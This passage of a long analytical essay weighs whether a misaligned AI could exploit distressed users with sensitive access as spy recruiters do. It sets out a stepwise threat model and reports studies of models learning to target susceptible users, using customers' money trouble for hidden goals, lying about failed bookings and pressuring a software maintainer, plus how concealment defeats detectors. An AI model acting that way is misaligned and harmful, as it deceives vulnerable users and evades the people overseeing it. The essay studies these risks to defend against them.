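| Grievance | Yes, often at length | Well for the anger, but from one side only | A complaints process that produces an answer |
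| Clumsy discipline | Yes, when the user wants help replying to a warning | Well for the wording, poorly for whether it was fair | A right of appeal, and prompt removal of access if the person leaves |

In all six rows, a chatbot would see the event more clearly than its effect on the user. A user who wants help answering a reprimand will probably paste it in, but he may not mention that he lies awake over it. David Charney thought that spies judged failure by their own private standards. If he is right, a chatbot could have every fact about a missed promotion and still misjudge what it meant to the user. None of these triggers shows that a person would betray anyone.

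To turn a user's crisis into a betrayal, an AI would have to notice the crisis, know that the user has useful access, gain his trust, present harmful help as a way out, and keep all of this hidden. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about once in 32 attempts. In practice the steps are not independent, since someone who trusts the AI is more likely to accept its help.

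### Noticing the crisis

An AI can easily notice a crisis that the user describes, and about one Claude conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability. Whether the AI then treats that user differently from everyone else matters more than whether it notices the crisis.

Training can teach a model to exploit a user's crisis without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small, openly available model that already behaved well, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still advising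 the rest properly.

The model told the two kinds of user apart by cues in the background information about them. In the main version, these cues suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the background did not describe them as gullible. Similar training also made Google's Gemma 2 models behave harmfully, including one with 27 billion parameters.

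Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn to sort users by how susceptible they are, but not how often feedback from real users would train it to do this.

Real users may create a milder version of the same pressure. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. They may have liked being told they were right, or wanted someone else to decide. Either way, a developer who trained a model on those ratings alone would reward it for such conversations.

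An AI may not need special training to use what a person discloses. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as companies' chat assistants and advise customers on 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended without instructions to favor either, then gave it instructions, hidden from the customer, to steer people toward the other. Each message included a sentence about the customer's situation, such as that money was extremely tight, and had a matching version with the opposite situation.

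Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden instruction, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Among the nine openly available models, the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when he said money was tight than when he said it was not an issue, and the corresponding difference for anxiety was 6.7 points. Customers with nobody to talk to fared no worse than those with friends and family, which is mildly reassuring because isolation was common among the vulnerable users in Sharma and colleagues' study.

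The models in this experiment acted on a company's instruction, not an aim of their own, and an AI with its own hidden aim might behave differently. Still, being given an aim was enough for most of them to start using a customer's troubles as an argument.

### Knowing who has useful access

There is much less evidence on whether an AI could tell who has access worth exploiting. Users often describe their jobs, but a chatbot may be unable to check this, and a job title is a poor guide to access. Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician, yet he could open top secret intelligence his job did not require. Human recruiters face the same difficulty with résumés, which may be one reason they ask candidates for a trial report.

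The nearest real-world evidence comes from the *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in August 2026. An AI agent under test had looked up the maintainers of an open-source software project and pressured one of them, unsuccessfully, to approve malicious code.

Few people would be both in crisis and have access useful to a misaligned AI. Suppose that one user in 1,000 had such access (an invented figure), and that crises were as common among these people as among everyone else. About one conversation in 300,000 would then involve a severely vulnerable person with useful access, or more than 300 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Many of these people would never mention their access.

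### Gaining trust

A chatbot often already has some of the trust that a recruiter would have to build. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked the AI for permission to make basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others sent romantic messages that the AI had written, apparently word for word, and some later regretted it because the messages did not sound like them. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential for this kind of harm.

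Agreement is one way to gain trust. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* summarizes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a human would. In tests with 2,405 participants, agreeable replies could make people surer that they were right and less likely to take responsibility or try to settle a disagreement. An employee angry with his supervisor might lose some of the doubt that would otherwise hold him back.

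Harrison Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* describes a man who turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" in 2024, when he and his fiancée were having relationship problems. According to her, he spent hours a day telling the chatbot what she said and did, and it diagnosed her with personality disorders. He became violent, moved out and harassed her online. The account of his decline is largely hers, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot had any purpose of its own, but if she is right, he came to believe the chatbot over her.

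A user who trusts a chatbot enough to follow its advice about his marriage may still refuse when it suggests something illegal. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe mostly concern relationships and daily life, so they offer little evidence about whether users would commit a crime on an AI's advice.

### Presenting harmful help as a way out

Ursula Wilder argues that a person in crisis develops tunnel vision and thinks only of ending the crisis. If so, he may not compare an offer of help with the alternatives. An AI could exploit this without lying, by leaving out alternatives such as bankruptcy or a complaint to a regulator.

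*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how current models respond to a distressed person who proposes a poor solution. Lee wrote three short conversations in which a user says his day was so hard that he felt he was dying, then that people treat him as past his prime at thirty. He ends by asking for something he thinks will make people respect him: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss, perhaps with drugs and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times with each of Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1, for 900 sessions in all.

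| Average per 100 sessions | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user that his solution would not fix the problem | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Helped him pursue it anyway | 0 | 91 | 99 |

All three models usually gave the warning, but two of them then supplied the help in nearly every session. Lee points out that a user in distress may take the help and ignore the warning. Claude's refusals also have a drawback, because an adult who wants to lose weight is entitled to information about it. Asked the same question about luxury goods each time, GPT warned and helped in 60 sessions, only warned in 26, and only helped in 14.

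These models accommodated the user rather than exploiting him. The user proposed the solution himself, and none of the requests was harmful in the way that selling secrets is. A model that helps someone choose a handbag might well refuse to help him betray his employer. Lee also used invented users, so the study does not show whether a real person would have ignored the warning.

Steering someone toward an option he did not propose is closer to exploitation. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and says that money is extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so it is unclear how many customers would have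 accepted such poor reasoning.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind measured how far people follow an AI. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it talk to people in Britain, the United States and India about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third of the 10,101 participants read cards with one-sided information instead. Of the rest, some talked to a version explicitly instructed to manipulate them, for example through guilt or fear, and others to a version without such instructions.

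In the policy conversations, manipulative language appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the version without them. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the manipulative one was no more effective than the other. On investments, both also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. Results on supplements were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already held. An AI with a hidden goal could therefore influence people on some subjects, and manipulation often added little to ordinary argument.

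AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

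The AI's advantage in these trials came from supplying a lot of information quickly, rather than from understanding a person's weak points. In the first experiment, it averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been able to practice against it. Its lead was also smaller with people who already knew more about the issue. An insider with a clearance usually knows that selling secrets means prison, so an AI would have few new facts to offer him.

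The stakes in all these trials were also low. Changing an opinion about policy carries no risk, a dollar or so is little to lose, and most people approve of giving to a children's charity. Nobody can ethically test whether an AI could persuade a desperate person to risk years in prison, so the trials leave that question open.

### Keeping it hidden

An exploitative AI would have to hide its purpose from the user and from the company that runs it, and the user would have to hide his plan from the people around him. A lawsuit described by Business Standard alleges similar secrecy by a user. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. If the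 allegation is true, ChatGPT cut her off from the people most able to stop her, although nothing suggests that it stood to gain from the result.

Standard tests can miss behavior that a model shows only to some users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful replies, the models scored the same as they had before the training. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did little to stop the harm.

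In a simulated booking service, a chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from its training data, the chatbot stopped lying but unexpectedly began nudging customers out of booking. A customer would eventually discover a false booking, but he might never realize that the chatbot had talked him out of a trip for its own benefit.

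Outside observers can detect exploitation better with training. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize replies that used a customer's situation as leverage. It was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. Language models without this training were right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the trained software missed more of these replies when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because comforting and exploiting someone involve many of the same words.

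It was much harder to tell whether the reply served a hidden goal. When the model was instructed to keep its goal secret and sound neutral, the software's AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.61, not far above guessing. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the software on several styles of concealment raised its AUC on the closed commercial models from 0.53 to 0.84. An investigator with a stored conversation might therefore see that an AI had used a man's debt against him but be unable to show why, at least without examples of that kind of concealment to learn from.

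### A confidant instead of an embassy

Human volunteers such as Ronald Pelton and Nathan Laatsch have to think of selling or giving away secrets on their own, then choose a government and contact it themselves. At each step they can lose their nerve or get caught. They also know they are dealing with an adversary, because they chose it.

A chatbot user does none of this. He may already have described his divorce and his job for ordinary reasons, and he does not think of the chatbot as an outside party. If an AI exploited those conversations, there would be no first approach, which is the most conspicuous step. The user might also never decide to betray anyone, because the AI could deceive him about what he was doing, as Dickson Yeo deceived an Army officer about who would read the officer's report.

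The missing steps also make the AI's task harder. A volunteer arrives with a motive and has already overcome his main objections. Someone who came for help with a custody dispute has no wish to harm his employer, so the AI would have to supply the whole idea. An ordinary chatbot could also give a man in debt bad advice or encourage his anger, but it has no money to offer him, which is what he needs most.

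### A few willing people

Like a foreign intelligence service, an AI that exploited people would need only a few of them to cooperate. Its main risk would be that anyone who refused might report the attempt.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would go along with an AI's harmful suggestion and one in 100 would report it. If the AI approached people one after another, the chance that someone would agree before anyone reported it would be about 9%. If only one in 10,000 would report it, the chance would be about 91%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of agreement to reporting. Making odd replies easier to report could therefore matter as much as making people harder to persuade.

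Exposure would also set an AI back more than a human recruiter, who can open another fake consulting site under a new name. A developer who receives one credible report about a model can search its stored conversations for similar cases, then retrain the model or withdraw it. An AI that approached thousands of people would find more willing ones, but it would also leave thousands of records that could expose it.

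Distress might make people more willing to help a misaligned AI, but not necessarily more discreet. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that the former tech worker Stein-Erik Soelberg had posted some of his exchanges with the chatbot on social media.

### Reasons to expect it and reasons to doubt it

Scale is the best-supported reason to expect exploitation. A foreign intelligence service must find people and write to them, while a popular chatbot hears from many people in crisis every day. Some of them would have useful access, even if the share were tiny. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI models need little prompting to use a person's troubles.

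The argument that intimacy would help an AI exploit a crisis is weaker than it sounds. People tell chatbots things they hide from colleagues, but the AI's advantage in the persuasion trials came from information, and loneliness made no measurable difference to how Jiang and colleagues' models treated customers. Most of these experiments covered only a single conversation, and intimacy may matter more over months.

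Patience has the least evidence behind it. An AI does not get tired or bored, but a long deception would require it to keep the same aim across many conversations, and models without memory carry nothing from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues trained models over exchanges of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to their unstable training method, so better methods might give a different result.

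The main reason for doubt is that there is no known case of a misaligned AI exploiting a user's crisis. According to his estate's lawsuit, Soelberg's mental health had deteriorated through a divorce in 2018, and ChatGPT later confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. He killed her and then himself. In his case, Wan's and that of the man who harassed his former fiancée, a chatbot allegedly reinforced a dangerous idea, but none involves an AI that sought out a person for his access or gained anything from what he did. The lack of cases is only moderate evidence, because a careful operation would be hard to detect, but it would be surprising if every such attempt had stayed hidden.

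Some models also refuse. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini often followed its instructions, but it exploited money trouble less with customers who were short of money than with those who were not. It advised one customer who was short of money against buying the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can evidently train this behavior out of a model, at least when a company's instructions cause it. But a model that refuses to exploit customers for a company may still have an aim of its own. Nine of the 15 models were also openly available, so anyone can run them without a developer's logs or filters.

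People in crisis are also unreliable helpers. William Kampiles told a former colleague about his Soviet contacts, and Kevin Mallory told the CIA and the FBI about some of his Chinese contacts. A human handler can meet a nervous source, judge his mood and bring money, but a chatbot would have only what the user typed. It could not tell whether he had done what he said or had already told his wife.

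## What turns people back before they act

The critical-path model calls anything that takes a person off the path a mitigating factor. Examples are a supportive spouse, treatment, belonging at work and a way out of debt. Researchers know less about these factors than about any other part of the model, because they build their case files from arrests, so people who turned back don't appear in them. If a man tells his wife that he is thinking of selling secrets and she talks him out of it, investigators will probably never learn of the conversation.

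Case files can also make effective help look useless. Shaw writes that therapy often lowers risk, but he points to many cases in which it did not prevent an insider act, and he warns security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is safe. Suppose 2,000 employees go through similar crises and half see a therapist. If four untreated employees and two treated ones become spies, the treated group has half the risk. The case files would cover the six spies, two of whom had a therapist, but not the 998 treated employees who stayed loyal. Even a full count would not prove that therapy worked, since people who seek help may already be less inclined to betray anyone.

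Edward Lee Howard's hesitation outside the Soviet consulate is a rare recorded case, but if the FBI is right that he met the KGB a year later, whatever held him back did not last.

### Help from the employer

The clearance rules reward people who deal with their debts. Matchinski (2018), an administrative judge, granted a conditional clearance to a man who had defaulted on about $22,379 in federal student loans. He had paid off $13,163 in other university debts and had sent $200 a month toward the federal loans for over a year before he entered a loan-rehabilitation program. At that rate, he would have needed more than nine years to repay the loans even without interest, so his conduct evidently mattered more than the balance.

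Late or token payments count for much less. *Debt Consolidation, Payment Plans, and Bankruptcy*, a post on a job site for cleared workers, describes a man who paid $100 on one debt and $50 on another after the government had formally challenged his clearance, and who lost his case. The same post notes that financial counseling alone does not reduce the debt. The Department of War's *Financial Readiness Security Clearance Tool Kit* (2025) gives military financial counselors a checklist for sessions about security concerns.

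Under these rules, a debtor can keep his clearance, but that doesn't show that counseling prevents espionage. It could plausibly have done so for someone like Ronald Pelton, who resigned from the NSA because he feared what it would do about his bankruptcy. A hardship loan would have suited the analyst whose credit union laughed at her request, because her former husband had left her with a fixed debt. It would probably have done less for Aldrich Ames, who received the $50,000 he asked for and kept taking money.

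Even a successful defense can be slow. In Dorsey (2026), an applicant with financial problems received a clearance nine months after the government issued its statement of concerns. An employee who spends that long wondering whether he will lose his job has a new source of stress besides the debt.

Help also avoids much of the base-rate problem that defeats screening. If an agency lends money to 1,000 employees and only one of them might ever have spied, the other 999 still benefit, whereas a wrong accusation can ruin a career.

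Fear often keeps people from asking for help. PERSEREC studied employee assistance programs, which offer counseling through the employer, in a report summarized on the website of NOIR, a project of David Charney's. Pentagon policy allowed cleared staff to get treatment, but many suspected they would lose their clearance if they used these programs, and some went to counselors outside the government. The study relied largely on interviews, so it is better evidence that the fear exists than of how common it is. An outside counselor may help just as much, but the employer will not learn that anything was wrong.

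Managers can offer some of this support themselves by talking with employees about their personal troubles and about clashes between the employer's rules and the groups they belong to. Shaw includes these conversations in "Enlightened Management". He warns that managers can raise the risk by overreacting to harmless associations. He presents these ideas as useful hypotheses and invites practitioners to test them against their own experience.

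Wilder recommends protecting a dismissed employee's dignity where possible and offering job-search help, psychological counseling and financial counseling. She bases this on captured spies, some of whom began spying while angry or desperate after losing a job or expecting to lose one. Howard's case is a poor test of support that starts on the last day of work. The CIA paid toward his psychiatric care and he still went to the KGB, according to the FBI, but that help came more than a year after his dismissal.

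She also considers belonging at work a form of security, because vulnerable people who feel accepted by colleagues are less likely to look for relief online or from someone who means to exploit them. She recommends frequent in-person events and volunteer groups that reach out to isolated colleagues. The CIA, for example, has a family day and holiday fundraisers. She also wants agencies to protect their classified online forums, where staff can criticize and dissent under their own names.

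Wilder gives no data on whether any of this reduces espionage, and Ames spied while working at the same CIA. The best support in her article is indirect. Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee in Ghana, had left a violent husband a few years before she began an affair with the man who became her handler. He threatened her, cut her off from the people around her and undermined her trust in the CIA and her most senior manager. He presumably isolated her because he thought her colleagues might stop her.

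### A way back after the first betrayal

Charney's proposal is for people who have already begun spying. He wants a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR, where a spy could surrender without going to prison. Stein (2014) explains in *Building a Better Mole Trap* that the spy would have to give a full and truthful account of the damage, lose his job and clearance for good, and pay restitution. The government would keep the case secret, which would spare his family the shame. Charney has since added heavy fines, confiscation of the spy's earnings and lifelong monitoring of his finances.

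NOIR says that agencies rarely detect spies on their own and usually have to wait for a defector to name them, which can take decades. A spy who surrenders early does less damage, and investigators learn sooner what he gave away. Under its proposal, spies whom the government catches would still face severe sentences, because that threat makes surrender attractive. The website compares this to witness protection, which persuaded mobsters to testify. But those mobsters gave evidence against more dangerous people, while a spy's handler is often a foreign officer whom no court can reach.

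Some former officials find the idea of promising spies no jail if they come back offensive. In Stein's *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail*, the retired FBI spy catcher Mike Rochford calls it "totally absurd" in a country based on the rule of law. Kevin Hulbert, formerly of the CIA, compares it to an amnesty for serial killers who promise to stop. An unnamed former counterintelligence official objects, more practically, that an exit would make spying more tempting: "Sell secrets. Get rich. If it isn't working, then pull the plug." Frank Figliuzzi, who once headed FBI counterintelligence, disliked the idea at first but came to think Charney had answered almost all of his objections.

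The objection that the offer would tempt people to spy depends partly on numbers. Suppose ten people each spy for ten years, for a total of 100 years. If the offer brings in three of them after two years, the total falls to 76, an average of 7.6 years per spy. Four more people tempted by the offer who behaved like the rest would add about 30 years, more than the 24 saved. These figures are invented, and years are a crude measure of damage, but NOIR concedes that the offer might weaken deterrence somewhat.

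Timing matters even more than this suggests. With Ames, the offer would have been most valuable in the eight weeks or so between his first approach to the Soviets and his betrayal of the CIA's sources. But by Charney's account, a new spy feels relieved and clever at first, and may not want to come back yet. The terms also suit someone facing life in prison better than someone who has done little. The State Department employee who wrote a report for Dickson Yeo was afraid of losing his pension, and an office that took his job would have done little to reassure him.

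### What monitoring does to loyalty

An employer can also look for signs of trouble instead of waiting for people to ask for help. Monitoring software can compare someone's behavior with their own past and flag changes. Research gives some support for detecting a crisis this way (people's wording changes before a breakup, for example), but much less for telling which unhappy people are dangerous.

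According to the large body of research Wilder summarizes, people dislike surveillance, but most accept some if they think it is necessary, fair and open. When it seems meant to control them, it causes resentment and hidden protest, raises stress and weakens loyalty. She also argues that it drives out independent, questioning people. This evidence concerns morale and loyalty in general and doesn't show that monitoring makes anyone spy. Powell's description of Charney's book contains a similar warning about distrust, but he has a rival program to promote.

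The two effects can be hard to separate. Shaw's software looks for people who express much more anger, blame and victimhood than their peers. If monitoring annoyed a whole office equally, that comparison would not show the annoyance. If monitoring annoyed only a few people, the software might flag them because they resented being monitored.

Wilder's example comes from biodefense. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivens, an Army microbiologist, who killed himself in 2008 before he could be tried. A federal biodefense center listed traits to look for in people who handle dangerous organisms, including stability, compliance and a positive attitude toward the screening program itself. Wilder doubts that assessors could measure these traits reliably and suspects that a laboratory staffed only by people who had them would do less inventive science.

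### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

People tell chatbots about their troubles without an employer monitoring them, so the chatbot's reply may be the first response to a crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets. Each model answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, then scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) against a protocol the researchers wrote with psychologists and other practitioners.

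| Share of replies scored as harmful | All messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The first column looks reassuring partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The scores are also approximate. GPT-4o mini came within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the two raters came within one point of each other 95% of the time.

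Results from the two OpenAI models, released about a year apart, suggest that developers have made progress. For messages about suicide, 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies scored in the middle of the scale, meaning they showed some care but omitted key safety steps, compared with 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's. OpenAI also tightened ChatGPT's safeguards for mental health conversations in 2025, but this test used the models without the app, so it cannot measure that change.

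Single messages cannot show how a conversation develops. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each with six models. Software played users whose distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. In half of the matched conversations the user was only distressed, and in the other half the user also held a delusion, such as believing that the AI was conscious.

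When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognized it about equally well in the ordinary and delusional conversations, but some failed to act on it. In the final phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the ordinary conversations and 22% of the delusional ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models. Claude was also more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, so avoiding confirming a delusion can lead a model to dismiss the user's feelings.

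The open models confirmed delusions less often when instructed to check for a delusion and then plan a response, but not when instructed to assess distress before replying. Even with the check, OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. The researchers think each premise a model accepts makes it harder for the model to object later. A chatbot that agrees for an hour that a user's agency has cheated him might have the same difficulty when he proposes revenge, but nobody tested this. The study left out delusions of persecution, which come closest to a workplace grievance.

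Both evaluations concern psychiatric emergencies, but most troubles on the critical path are not emergencies. A man who asked how to pay his mortgage after a divorce would probably fall under "no crisis" in the first study. Suicidal thoughts may still be relevant. Shaw suspects that the despair behind them can lead some people to insider acts instead, though he calls this a possibility and has only begun to collect cases. Jeffrey Carney had thought about suicide on the night he crossed to East Berlin.

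### Safeguards against exploitation

A model that handles emergencies well could still exploit a user's debt, so developers would have to test for that separately. Random conversations are a poor test because, if a model mistreated one user in 1,000, a sample of 500 users would have only a 39% chance of including one of them. Testers can instead write pairs of conversations that differ in a single detail, as Aquilina and colleagues did with delusions. One user could mention a security clearance and a large debt, and the other could mention neither. If the advice differed in a way that served the AI and not the user, the testers would have found a problem.

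Limits on memory would make it harder for an AI to assemble a picture of someone's job, debts and marriage over several months. But they would also keep it from noticing that the person was getting worse. They would not help within one long conversation, and the failures that Aquilina and colleagues found took only 16 turns. A developer could delete a conversation from the model's memory but keep a locked copy so that investigators could see what the AI did.

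Independent reviewers could then check some of those records, but not all. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a large service would have about 300,000 severe cases a day. If a reviewer could read 100 a day, reading them all would take 3,000 people, while a 1% sample would take 30. Software would have to select the conversations, and reviewers would also need to read some it didn't select to learn what it misses.

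Clear rules on when to refer someone to human help are easiest to write for emergencies. Under Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' protocol, an AI responding to someone with suicidal thoughts should ideally ask about immediate danger, give local crisis resources, encourage contact with a professional or someone the person trusts, and follow up. Aquilina and colleagues also urge developers to make routes to crisis support visible. A helpline number would be of little use to a clearance holder in debt. A better rule would have the AI suggest a credit counselor and explain that a steady repayment plan can count in his favor, without promising that it will save his clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00491*, Mason (2025) found one applicant's evidence insufficient. If a user talked about taking secrets to an outsider, the AI should refuse to help and refer him to a lawyer or an inspector general.

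People confide in chatbots partly because they believe no human is listening, so oversight conflicts with privacy here. Telling users who may read their conversations, and why, would be fairer, and Wilder's summary suggests that they would accept oversight more readily, though some would still say less. A narrow rule could limit reviewers to judging what the AI wrote, except when there is a threat to life, and forbid them to report a user's debts or opinions to an employer. It is harder to decide what a reviewer should do after reading a serious plan to sell secrets. Reporting it might stop a spy, but if clearance holders came to expect such reports, they might avoid chatbots for the same reason some avoided their employers' counselors.
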